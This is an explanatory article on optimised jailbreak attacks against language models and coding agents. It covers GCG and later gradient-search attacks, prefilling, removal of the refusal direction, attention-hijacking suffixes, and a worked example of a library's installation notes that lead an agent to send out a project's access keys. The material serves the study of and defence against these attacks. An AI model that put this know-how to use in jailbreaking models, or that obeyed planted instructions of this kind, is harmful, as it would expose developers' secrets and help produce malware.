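# Automatically optimised jailbreak prompts and what they mean for AI coding assistants

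## What jailbreaks, optimised prompts and coding assistants are

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, often by claiming to be researchers or by giving the model a role to play. An optimised prompt is an attack text that an algorithm finds. The algorithm proposes candidates, scores each by how close it brings the model to the attacker's goal, keeps the best and repeats the process. Some optimised prompts read as ordinary English. Others contain an adversarial suffix, which is a short, often unreadable string of tokens at the end of the request.

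A coding assistant is a language-model tool that completes, writes or edits code for a developer. If a jailbreak succeeds, the assistant can write working malware. Many newer assistants also open files written by other people and run commands on the developer's machine, so hostile text that reaches the model can lead to harmful actions as well as bad answers.

### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

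A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the tokens so far. After the Python fragment `import numpy as`, for example, the token `np` takes nearly all the probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is therefore a product over the steps:

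$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so attackers can change any part of the input to shift the probability of everything that follows.

Training sets the model's probabilities in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that base models follow instructions poorly and reproduce the toxicity of their training data. Developers then tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers, and use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer it towards outputs that human raters prefer. Safety training is the part of this tuning that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. After it, a reply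 to a request for ransomware is most likely to open with an apology. Products may add separate filters around the model, but the model's own refusals come from the same probabilities that produce code, and a compliant answer still has a small probability.

Carlini and colleagues found that once a model begins a reply with harmful output, it keeps producing it without further pressure from the attacker. A search can therefore score a candidate prompt by how likely the model is to begin its reply with a few chosen words. This takes one pass through the model, whereas generating and checking a complete answer takes many.

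Explanations of why safety training leaves such openings are partly interpretation. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of hand-written attacks, proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other, for instance by asking for a reply that starts with an agreeable phrase or by forbidding the usual wording of a refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle requests in forms it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same account and tests the second cause by combining attack techniques that models resist individually. Mismatched generalisation plausibly explains unreadable suffixes too, since few safety-training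 examples probably ended in a string of nonsense.

### One input from many authors

A chat model always receives the user's words as part of a longer input. In the layout that Zou and colleagues describe, the input has four parts, in this order: a system prompt, in which the developer tells the model how to behave; a marker that opens the user's turn; the user's text; and a marker at which the model begins its reply. The user controls only the text between the two markers.

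A coding agent is a coding assistant that acts over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and installing packages. The software around the model, called the agent framework, assembles the input and carries out the model's tool calls. If a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test, the input might contain the following parts, though their order and labels differ between products.

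| Part of the input | Who writes it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company behind the agent | Descriptions of the tools; rules on when to ask permission |
| Rule file, such as AGENTS.md | The project's maintainers, or anyone whose changes they accept | Standing instructions, such as which test command to use |
| User request | The developer | "Fix the failing date test" |
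| Repository files | All past contributors, and the authors of any copied code | The test, the function under test, a README |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the source | Test logs, web pages, the documentation of a package |

The model's first output may be a call to open the test file. The framework opens it, appends the contents to the input and runs the model again, repeating this process until the job is finished. After twenty rounds, the developer's own sentence may be a tiny fraction of the text. The framework also automatically loads the rule file, whose purpose is to carry instructions. Because this file is stored in the repository, a developer who downloads a stranger's project can also end up giving the model the stranger's standing instructions.

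Role tags label each stretch of text and are supposed to show the model who wrote it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the intended ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and tool output should inform the model without commanding it. To see whether models represent this ranking internally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They trained it on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening on the model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when user tags enclosed the entire conversation, so style outweighed the tags. One conversation is limited evidence,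 but they also found on other models that text in a user's style still registered mostly as user text inside tool tags.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from an outsider runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the text as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent separation between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. The NCSC therefore thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

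How much this matters depends on the kind of assistant. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists GitHub Copilot as a tool for code completion, Cursor as an editor for programming by conversation, and Claude Code and Gemini CLI as terminal tools that developers can hand whole tasks to. One product may offer several of these modes.

- **Code completion** takes the code around the cursor and suggests what comes next. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.
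- **Chat in the editor** answers questions and proposes edits, usually with selected files in the input. The developer can still read a proposal before applying it.
- **Agents** act between one human message and the next, so a command may take effect before anyone has read it.

Code completion tools have limited capabilities, but an attacker may control the text immediately before their output. In a chat, a marker always separates the attacker's text from the reply, which Carlini and colleagues note makes attacks considerably harder.

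### The user as attacker, and the stranger as attacker

A user asks a coding assistant for a program that encrypts a victim's files and displays a ransom demand, and the model refuses. If the user adds an optimised suffix to the same request and the model then writes the program, the user has jailbroken the model. The attacker in this case is the user, and the harm falls on people outside the conversation.

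Suppose an honest developer asks a coding agent to add a library to a web application. The library's author has hidden a passage in the installation notes telling AI agents to send the project's access keys to an outside server. The agent opens the notes, the model follows the passage as though it were part of the job, and the agent sends the keys to the server. The developer is the victim of prompt injection, an attack in which someone other than the user hides instructions in material a model reads.

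A user who jailbreaks a model doesn't need to be stealthy, as Carlini and colleagues point out, whereas a third party who plants instructions in a file may face stricter constraints, because a developer might look at the file. The third party may not have a refusal to overcome, since agents often upload files for legitimate reasons, but the planted text has to make the model treat a document as an order. If the model would refuse that order even from its own user, the attacker has to overcome the refusal as well. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, accordingly lists the use of tools among the purposes of a jailbreak.

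The literature uses these terms more loosely than this. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. His own definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires trusted text to be joined with untrusted text, which may come from the user. Ye and colleagues likewise count a user's message as an injection if it imitates a more privileged role. For coding tools, it is more useful to distinguish the two by who the attacker is, because that determines who needs protection from whom.

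A search algorithm can ignore the dividing line altogether. Carlini and colleagues write the model's input as $P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post}$, where the bars join pieces of text, $X$ is the part the attacker controls, and the other two parts are fixed. In the ransomware case $P_{pre}$ holds the system prompt and the request, $X$ is the suffix, and $P_{post}$ is the marker that opens the reply. The target is the beginning of a compliant answer. In the library case $P_{pre}$ holds the system prompt, the developer's request and the first part of the notes, $X$ is the planted passage, and $P_{post}$ is whatever follows it. The target is now a tool call that uploads the keys. Either way the algorithm looks for

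$$\max_{X} \; p(\text{target} \mid P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post})$$

and nothing in the calculation depends on who supplied $X$. Carlini and colleagues themselves expected their attacks to be practical in both settings. The injector does have one extra difficulty, which is having to guess the surrounding text. The obvious remedy is to optimise $X$ over many guesses at once. Attackers obtain a universal prompt, one attack text that works for many different requests, in much the same way.

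### What an attacker can see, and what counts as success

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights, from which it can compute gradients and token probabilities. A gradient estimates how replacing a given input token would change the score, so the algorithm can rank thousands of replacements without trying them all. A black-box attack can only send inputs and see outputs. The US standards agency NIST also classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*.

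Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked out what the gradient saves. Their method changes single characters in a text to make a classifier mislabel it. For a swap of character $a$ for character $b$ at one position, the estimated increase in the classifier's error $J$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

and a single backward pass through the network supplies this figure for every position and every character. Without gradients, an attacker has to run the classifier once for each possible swap. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, that means about 14,000 runs at each step. Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the saving larger still.

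Attackers have the weights of open models but not of closed commercial ones. To attack a closed model, they can optimise a prompt against a surrogate, a model or agent they control that stands in for the real target. A prompt transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was optimised on.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases that a judge counts as successful. The result depends on the choice of judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, and on whether attempts or test cases are counted. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, the ASR is 5% by attempts and 50% by test cases.

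### Automatic search before mid-2023

The search for hostile inputs began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible change to a picture could alter how a network classified it. The same altered pictures often fooled networks with other designs or other training data, an early case of transfer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and derived a fast way to compute such changes. Text is harder to attack because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead used gradients to choose which characters to swap, and fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of the texts they attacked, even when they required the wrong answer to carry 90% confidence. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking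 and Analyzing NLP* (2019) extended the idea to text generation. A nonsensical six-token trigger, found on a small version of the model GPT-2, drew racist output from both that version and a larger one. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin, Razeghi and colleagues used trigger tokens to test what language models know. They added the tokens to film reviews, used gradients to shortlist replacements and kept whichever scored best. This raised one model's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative to 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for a hand-written prompt. Meanwhile, people still devised the jailbreaks that worked on chat models by hand, which, as Zou and colleagues observe, took substantial effort.

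In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two of the best automatic attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model with safety tuning. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens to make the model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. To find out whether the model was strong or the attacks were weak, the researchers built tests with known solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but a suitable context, such as an earlier opening bracket, can make it produce a closing bracket instead. The researchers found many such rare cases by brute force, then checked whether the attacks could find a context that produced the same rare token. ARCA solved 11% of the tests, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because the attacks missed solutions that were known to exist, their failure against Vicuna was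 not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

The tests used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models required too much computation, so they could not show that a toxic prompt for Vicuna existed. The same researchers found a stronger hint in models that accept pictures as well as text. An attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously, and the researchers produced toxic output from these models in every case they tried. They conjectured that a better search over text would also break models with safety training. The following month, Zou and colleagues published such a search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which is closely related to AutoPrompt.

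## Gradient search with access to the model's weights: the GCG attack

GCG, the white-box attack by Zou and colleagues, adds a suffix to a request the model would refuse. It then uses the model's gradients to change the suffix one token at a time until a compliant reply becomes likely. Many later attacks reuse GCG's objective or search method, and much of the research into why adversarial suffixes work uses GCG suffixes.

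### The loss

The search needs a number that falls as the model comes closer to complying. Zou and colleagues choose a target, which is the opening of a compliant reply, and take the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$-token target. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, with one term for each target token.

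Suppose the target has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, each calculated with the earlier target tokens in place. Their product is 0.04, and the loss is $-\ln 0.04 = 3.22$. A better suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which raises the product to 0.378 and lowers the loss to 0.97. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the model will open with the target about 38% of the time, up from 4%. Here, about four-fifths of the fall in the loss comes from the first token, which is where a refusal and a compliant reply diverge.

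For the ransomware request, the target might be "Sure, here is a program that encrypts a victim's files". Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a reply because, as Carlini and colleagues had found, a model that begins a harmful reply usually continues it. They did not target a complete answer because a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be less likely than others. A complete answer also suits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work for many.

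The target repeats the request because the single word "Sure" would be too short. The search might find a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, and the model would then say "Sure" and tell a joke. Even with the longer target, the loss measures only the opening of the reply, so a suffix can produce agreement without the content the attacker wanted. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports such a failure on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. The GCG suffix made both models comply, but with answers about subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the replies to the training requests averaged 0.049 and 0.026.

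### One step of the search

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the attack by Zou, Wang and colleagues, puts the vocabulary of models like Llama at about 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. Even if the attacker changes only one token, there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps, and testing each one takes a pass through the model.

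The gradient reduces this number. A model initially represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, in which the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model multiplies this list by a table of learned numbers, and the multiplication also works for values between 0 and 1. No real token corresponds to such a mixture, but the software can still calculate how the loss would respond if the entry for another token rose slightly above zero. For the token at position $i$, this calculation gives the gradient

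$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

where $e_{x_i}$ is the one-hot vector. The result contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. A large negative number suggests that putting that token at position $i$ would lower the loss.

With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the model forwards and backwards once to obtain the gradients for all 20 positions.
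2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the largest negative gradients. The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, or 0.8% of the 640,000.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on each of the 512 altered inputs and calculates the exact loss.
5. It makes the swap that gave the lowest loss, and the next step begins from the new suffix.

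A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 swaps, which is fewer than an exhaustive search would test to make its first change.

The exact evaluation in the fourth item is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a whole token is a large change, so a highly ranked token may raise the loss. The loss can still go up on a given step, because the published algorithm compares the 512 candidates only with each other and all of them may be worse than the current suffix.

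Like GCG, AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, shortlists replacements and evaluates them exactly, but it chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. If it is working on position 7, it misses the most useful swap when that swap is at position 3. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all the positions. This change had a surprisingly large effect on Zou and colleagues' results, although they describe it as seemingly minor.

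### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests. Each request has its own target, such as an opening that promises a phishing email or one that promises a keylogger, but all of them share the suffix $p$. For $m$ requests, the search minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p)$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request and the bars join it to the suffix. The algorithm also adds up the gradients, after scaling them to a common length so that no single request dominates the shortlist.

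Zou and colleagues found that optimising the suffix for all the requests from the start gave worse results than adding them gradually. Their algorithm begins with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Testing a candidate swap takes one pass through the model per request, so with 25 requests, a step that tests 512 candidates takes 12,800 passes.

An attacker can include losses from several models in the same sum to look for a suffix that will transfer to other models. Adding the gradients is simple if the models divide text into the same tokens, as different sizes of Vicuna do.

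### Results on two small models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, open chat models with about seven billion parameters each. They wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, which has two parts. The first is a set of 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The second is a set of 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. A person sometimes had to judge whether the model had made such an attempt.

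The researchers individually attacked the first 100 items of each part. They then optimised one suffix per model on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others. All figures below are success rates.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string, separate prompt for each | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Behaviour, separate suffix for each | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
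| One suffix, the 25 training behaviours | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, 100 held-out behaviours | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

GCG's results on Vicuna support Carlini and colleagues' suspicion that earlier attacks failed there because the searches were weak. GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is largest when the model has to output an exact string, with every token correct. AutoPrompt does nearly as well for behaviours on Vicuna, so searching all positions seems to matter most when the target is hard to reach.

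On Llama-2, the universal suffix did better than suffixes made for single requests. One possible reason is that a suffix fitted to one request can reach a low loss by exploiting a quirk of that request's wording, which is harder for a suffix that must work on 25 requests. The universal search also uses far more computation.

These results are from 2023 on small models, and later researchers often obtained lower rates. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. Part of the spread may come from comparing different tests, since the 88% is for a universal suffix on the behaviours it was trained on, and Zou and colleagues report only 56% when a separate suffix is optimised for each behaviour. Results also vary by chance because the algorithm draws its candidates at random. In *Sockpuppetting*'s own experiments, GCG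 did about as well as no attack on Gemma and Llama-3.1. The paper suggests that newer models have probably been trained against well-known attacks, but it also acknowledges that its version of GCG stopped early when it ran out of improvements, which may have weakened the attack.

GCG's success rate also depends on the harmful requests used to test it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured a rate of 65.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with AdvBench, but 36.5% with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 other harmful instructions. A success rate for GCG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model, requests and judge were used.

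### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

GCG's loss concerns only the opening of the reply, and yet the harmful content usually follows. Qi and colleagues explain this by what they call shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of its output. Let $h$ be a harmful reply to a request $x$, with $h_1$ as its first token and $h_{>1}$ as the rest. Then

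$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful reply to zero by bringing the probability of its first token to zero, even if the probability of the rest, given that token, stays at 1. Such a model appears safe in ordinary use, but it completes the harmful reply if anything forces it past the first token.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues took the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who begin with a refusal don't then help, so safety training can prevent many harmful replies by making a refusal opening likely.

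Qi and colleagues then compared the chat model with the base model on a set of harmful answers, measuring how far their probabilities differed at each token. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The researchers attribute this to how chat models are trained. Human writers do not naturally write examples in which someone begins a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after one.

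A prefilling attack exploits the weakness directly. The attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, which some interfaces allow, and the model continues it. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed the answer harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given five harmful tokens, and in 57.0% when given 40. On this account, GCG also works by getting the reply to begin harmfully, but it does so by finding a prompt suffix that makes the model write the opening itself.

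Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by training a model to remove the weakness. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts to answer a harmful request, for up to 100 tokens, and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
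| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The fall in GCG's success is good evidence that suffixes work partly because safety training is shallow. But prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG still succeeded about half as often as before on HEx-PHI. If a suffix only produced a compliant opening, the extra training should have stopped both attacks about equally well. A suffix remains in the input while the model writes the rest of its reply, so it may also make the model less likely to refuse later.

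More recent work supports the account for prefilling, with one qualification. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses harmful tokens deep into a reply. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard method, and the models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examines the model's activations there. From these activations, harmful replies became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as the replies grew longer. Late in a reply, the model therefore still contains information that something is wrong, even though this may no longer lead to a refusal.

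### The refusal direction

Another line of research looks for refusal in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it passes through the layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

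$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This can be done at any layer and at any of the tokens that follow the instruction, so they tried the candidates and kept the one that controlled refusal best. To remove it, they subtracted from every activation $\mathbf{x}$ its component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

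This made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, answer harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model declined because it said the information could be dangerous.

A suffix can change a model's activations only indirectly, through the input. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat refused, and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations for the plain instructions pointed strongly along the refusal direction. The random suffixes left this almost unchanged, while the adversarial suffix made the activations resemble those for harmless instructions. This shows that not just any added nonsense has the same effect, but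 the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one adversarial suffix on one model.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, carried out a much larger test. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for four open models, which gave them 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each suffix on the other requests. For every pair of request and suffix they measured the "suffix push", the distance by which the suffix moves the activation back along the refusal direction:

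$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}}, \mathbf{r} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}}, \mathbf{r} \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results, which measures how far the activation $\mathbf{a}$ extends along $\mathbf{r}$. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests they hadn't been optimised for. Requests that activated the refusal direction weakly to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

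These findings help to explain universal suffixes. A push away from refusal depends little on the subject of the request, so a suffix that achieves it for a phishing email may also achieve it for a keylogger. Ball and colleagues also found that shifts at right angles to the refusal direction were associated with success, to a degree that varied between models, so the push does not fully explain how the suffixes work.

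Later research also disputes the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differ, but steering a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal even if the model also represents refusal in others. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a signal for harmfulness from a signal for refusal. The second result suggests that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that harmful replies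 remain recognisable inside the model as they continue.

### Attention drawn to the suffix

In the experiment on Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues also examined how a few nonsensical tokens can change the activations. Models pass information between tokens through attention, in which the activation at one position takes in a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions. Many attention heads do this in parallel. The researchers picked out the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed far less to refusal.

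Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions, for nearly 900,000 prompts in all. Although each suffix was optimised for only one request, most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

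To find how the suffix acts, they took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows it. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the marker tokens between the user's message and the reply, but only a few failed when they blocked attention to the reply's opening words. They also copied the attention outputs at the marker from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same instructions, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Because these experiments intervene in the computation, they are stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and success.

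The same method helps explain why Qi and colleagues' extra training worked less well against GCG than against prefilling. Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with an affirmative opening, so the suffix didn't have to produce one, and again blocked the route to the marker. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. GCG suffixes also made prefilling more successful than neutral suffixes did. The suffixes therefore affect the rest of the reply, even though the loss depends only on the opening.

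Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how strongly a suffix dominates the marker. If $Y$ is the total attention output at the last marker token in a given layer and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle Y_{\text{suffix}}, Y \rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

and the shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had shares about one and a half times as large as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the instruction's own share shrank. Across 350 suffixes, those with larger shares tended to work on more instructions, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. That is a moderate relationship, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

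Changing this share changed the success rate. When the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the marker to the suffix, suffixes optimised for one request worked on an average of 20.9% of instructions on Gemma2, up from 11.2%. The average rose from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. The researchers also reduced the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their size. The success rate on a set of prompts then fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models, while scores on tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points or less. GCG had produced those suffixes before the researchers changed the models, so the result supports the explanation but does not show that the change would stop an attacker who knew about it.

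Together with the work on refusal directions, these experiments suggest the following sequence. The marker takes in less information from the harmful instruction, so its activation points less towards refusal. The model then becomes less likely to start with an apology and more likely to start with "Sure", and shallow safety training does little to prevent the tokens that follow. No single experiment has traced the whole sequence in a large model. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with a two-billion-parameter model. They measured how much the suffix contributes at the marker but did not establish how that contribution relates to the refusal direction.

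The optimised tokens can also go inside the request, rather than at the end of the message. *SlotGCG* (2026) describes a way to insert them there, which raised the success rate of several GCG variants on most of the models tested and brought one variant to 94% on Llama-2-13B. This is compatible with the attention explanation, because the marker can attend to any earlier token, but no one has yet shown that tokens inside the request work through the same mechanism as a suffix.

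### From open weights to products

White-box tests are better at revealing a model's weaknesses than at certifying that it is safe. A successful GCG attack proves that some input defeats the model's safety training, but a failed attack does not prove that no such input exists, as the earlier failures on Vicuna showed. Size alone does not appear to protect a model. In a comparison that Arditi and colleagues report, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, 28.0% for the 13-billion version and 36.0% for the 70-billion version.

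If a coding assistant is built on an open model, an attacker can download the same weights and run GCG on them. But a user who runs the model on their own machine hardly needs a suffix, because they can edit the weights instead. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction this way, and estimate that it costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. GCG is more relevant when someone else runs the model, as with a hosted service or a developer's agent that reads an attacker's files. The attacker can then optimise a suffix on a private copy, but cannot change the weights in use and has to guess the text that the product places around the suffix.

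That surrounding text can make a large difference. After Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2-7B, harmful requests succeeded 79.9% of the time without the model's standard system prompt and 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8% without and 79.2% with, so a system prompt does not reliably lower the success rate. These measurements are for edited weights, not suffixes, but they show why a success rate for a bare model may not hold for a product built on it. GCG's loss also does not account for filters that a product adds.

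The attack works on closed models only if text optimised on an open model transfers to them, and transfer varies greatly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG text optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B to hijack agents succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further optimisation on open models does not guarantee a better attack on other models. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the four models was still decreasing slowly.

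## Later white-box attacks, from readable prompts to algorithms written by AI agents

GCG changes only one token per step, and a run can stall before the model complies. Its loss measures only the opening of a reply, and its suffixes are gibberish that a filter can recognise. An attacker may also have to repeat hours of computation for each new request. Later attacks mostly keep GCG's framework and replace the part that causes one of these problems. In 2026, researchers also had AI coding agents write new versions of the search algorithm.

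### Faster search

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up GCG by letting it change several tokens in one step. The attack, I-GCG, tests single-token swaps and ranks them by loss, as GCG does. It then combines the seven best swaps, adding the next-best swap each time. If the three best swaps change positions 3, 11 and 17, I-GCG tests a suffix with changes at 3 and 11, then one with changes at all three, and so on, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It tests the combinations because two swaps that help separately may not help together. The extra tests lengthen each step by less than 2%.

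I-GCG also starts with a suffix that already works on an easy request, instead of a row of exclamation marks. The opening it tries to make the model produce is longer too, because it includes a statement that the answer is harmful. Jia and colleagues added this statement because some GCG suffixes made the model give the target opening and then refuse. They tested each change on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 AdvBench requests.

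| Version of the attack | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| GCG, several tokens per step | 72% | 418 |
| GCG, starting from a working suffix | 68% | 180 |
| GCG, longer target | 82% | 955 |
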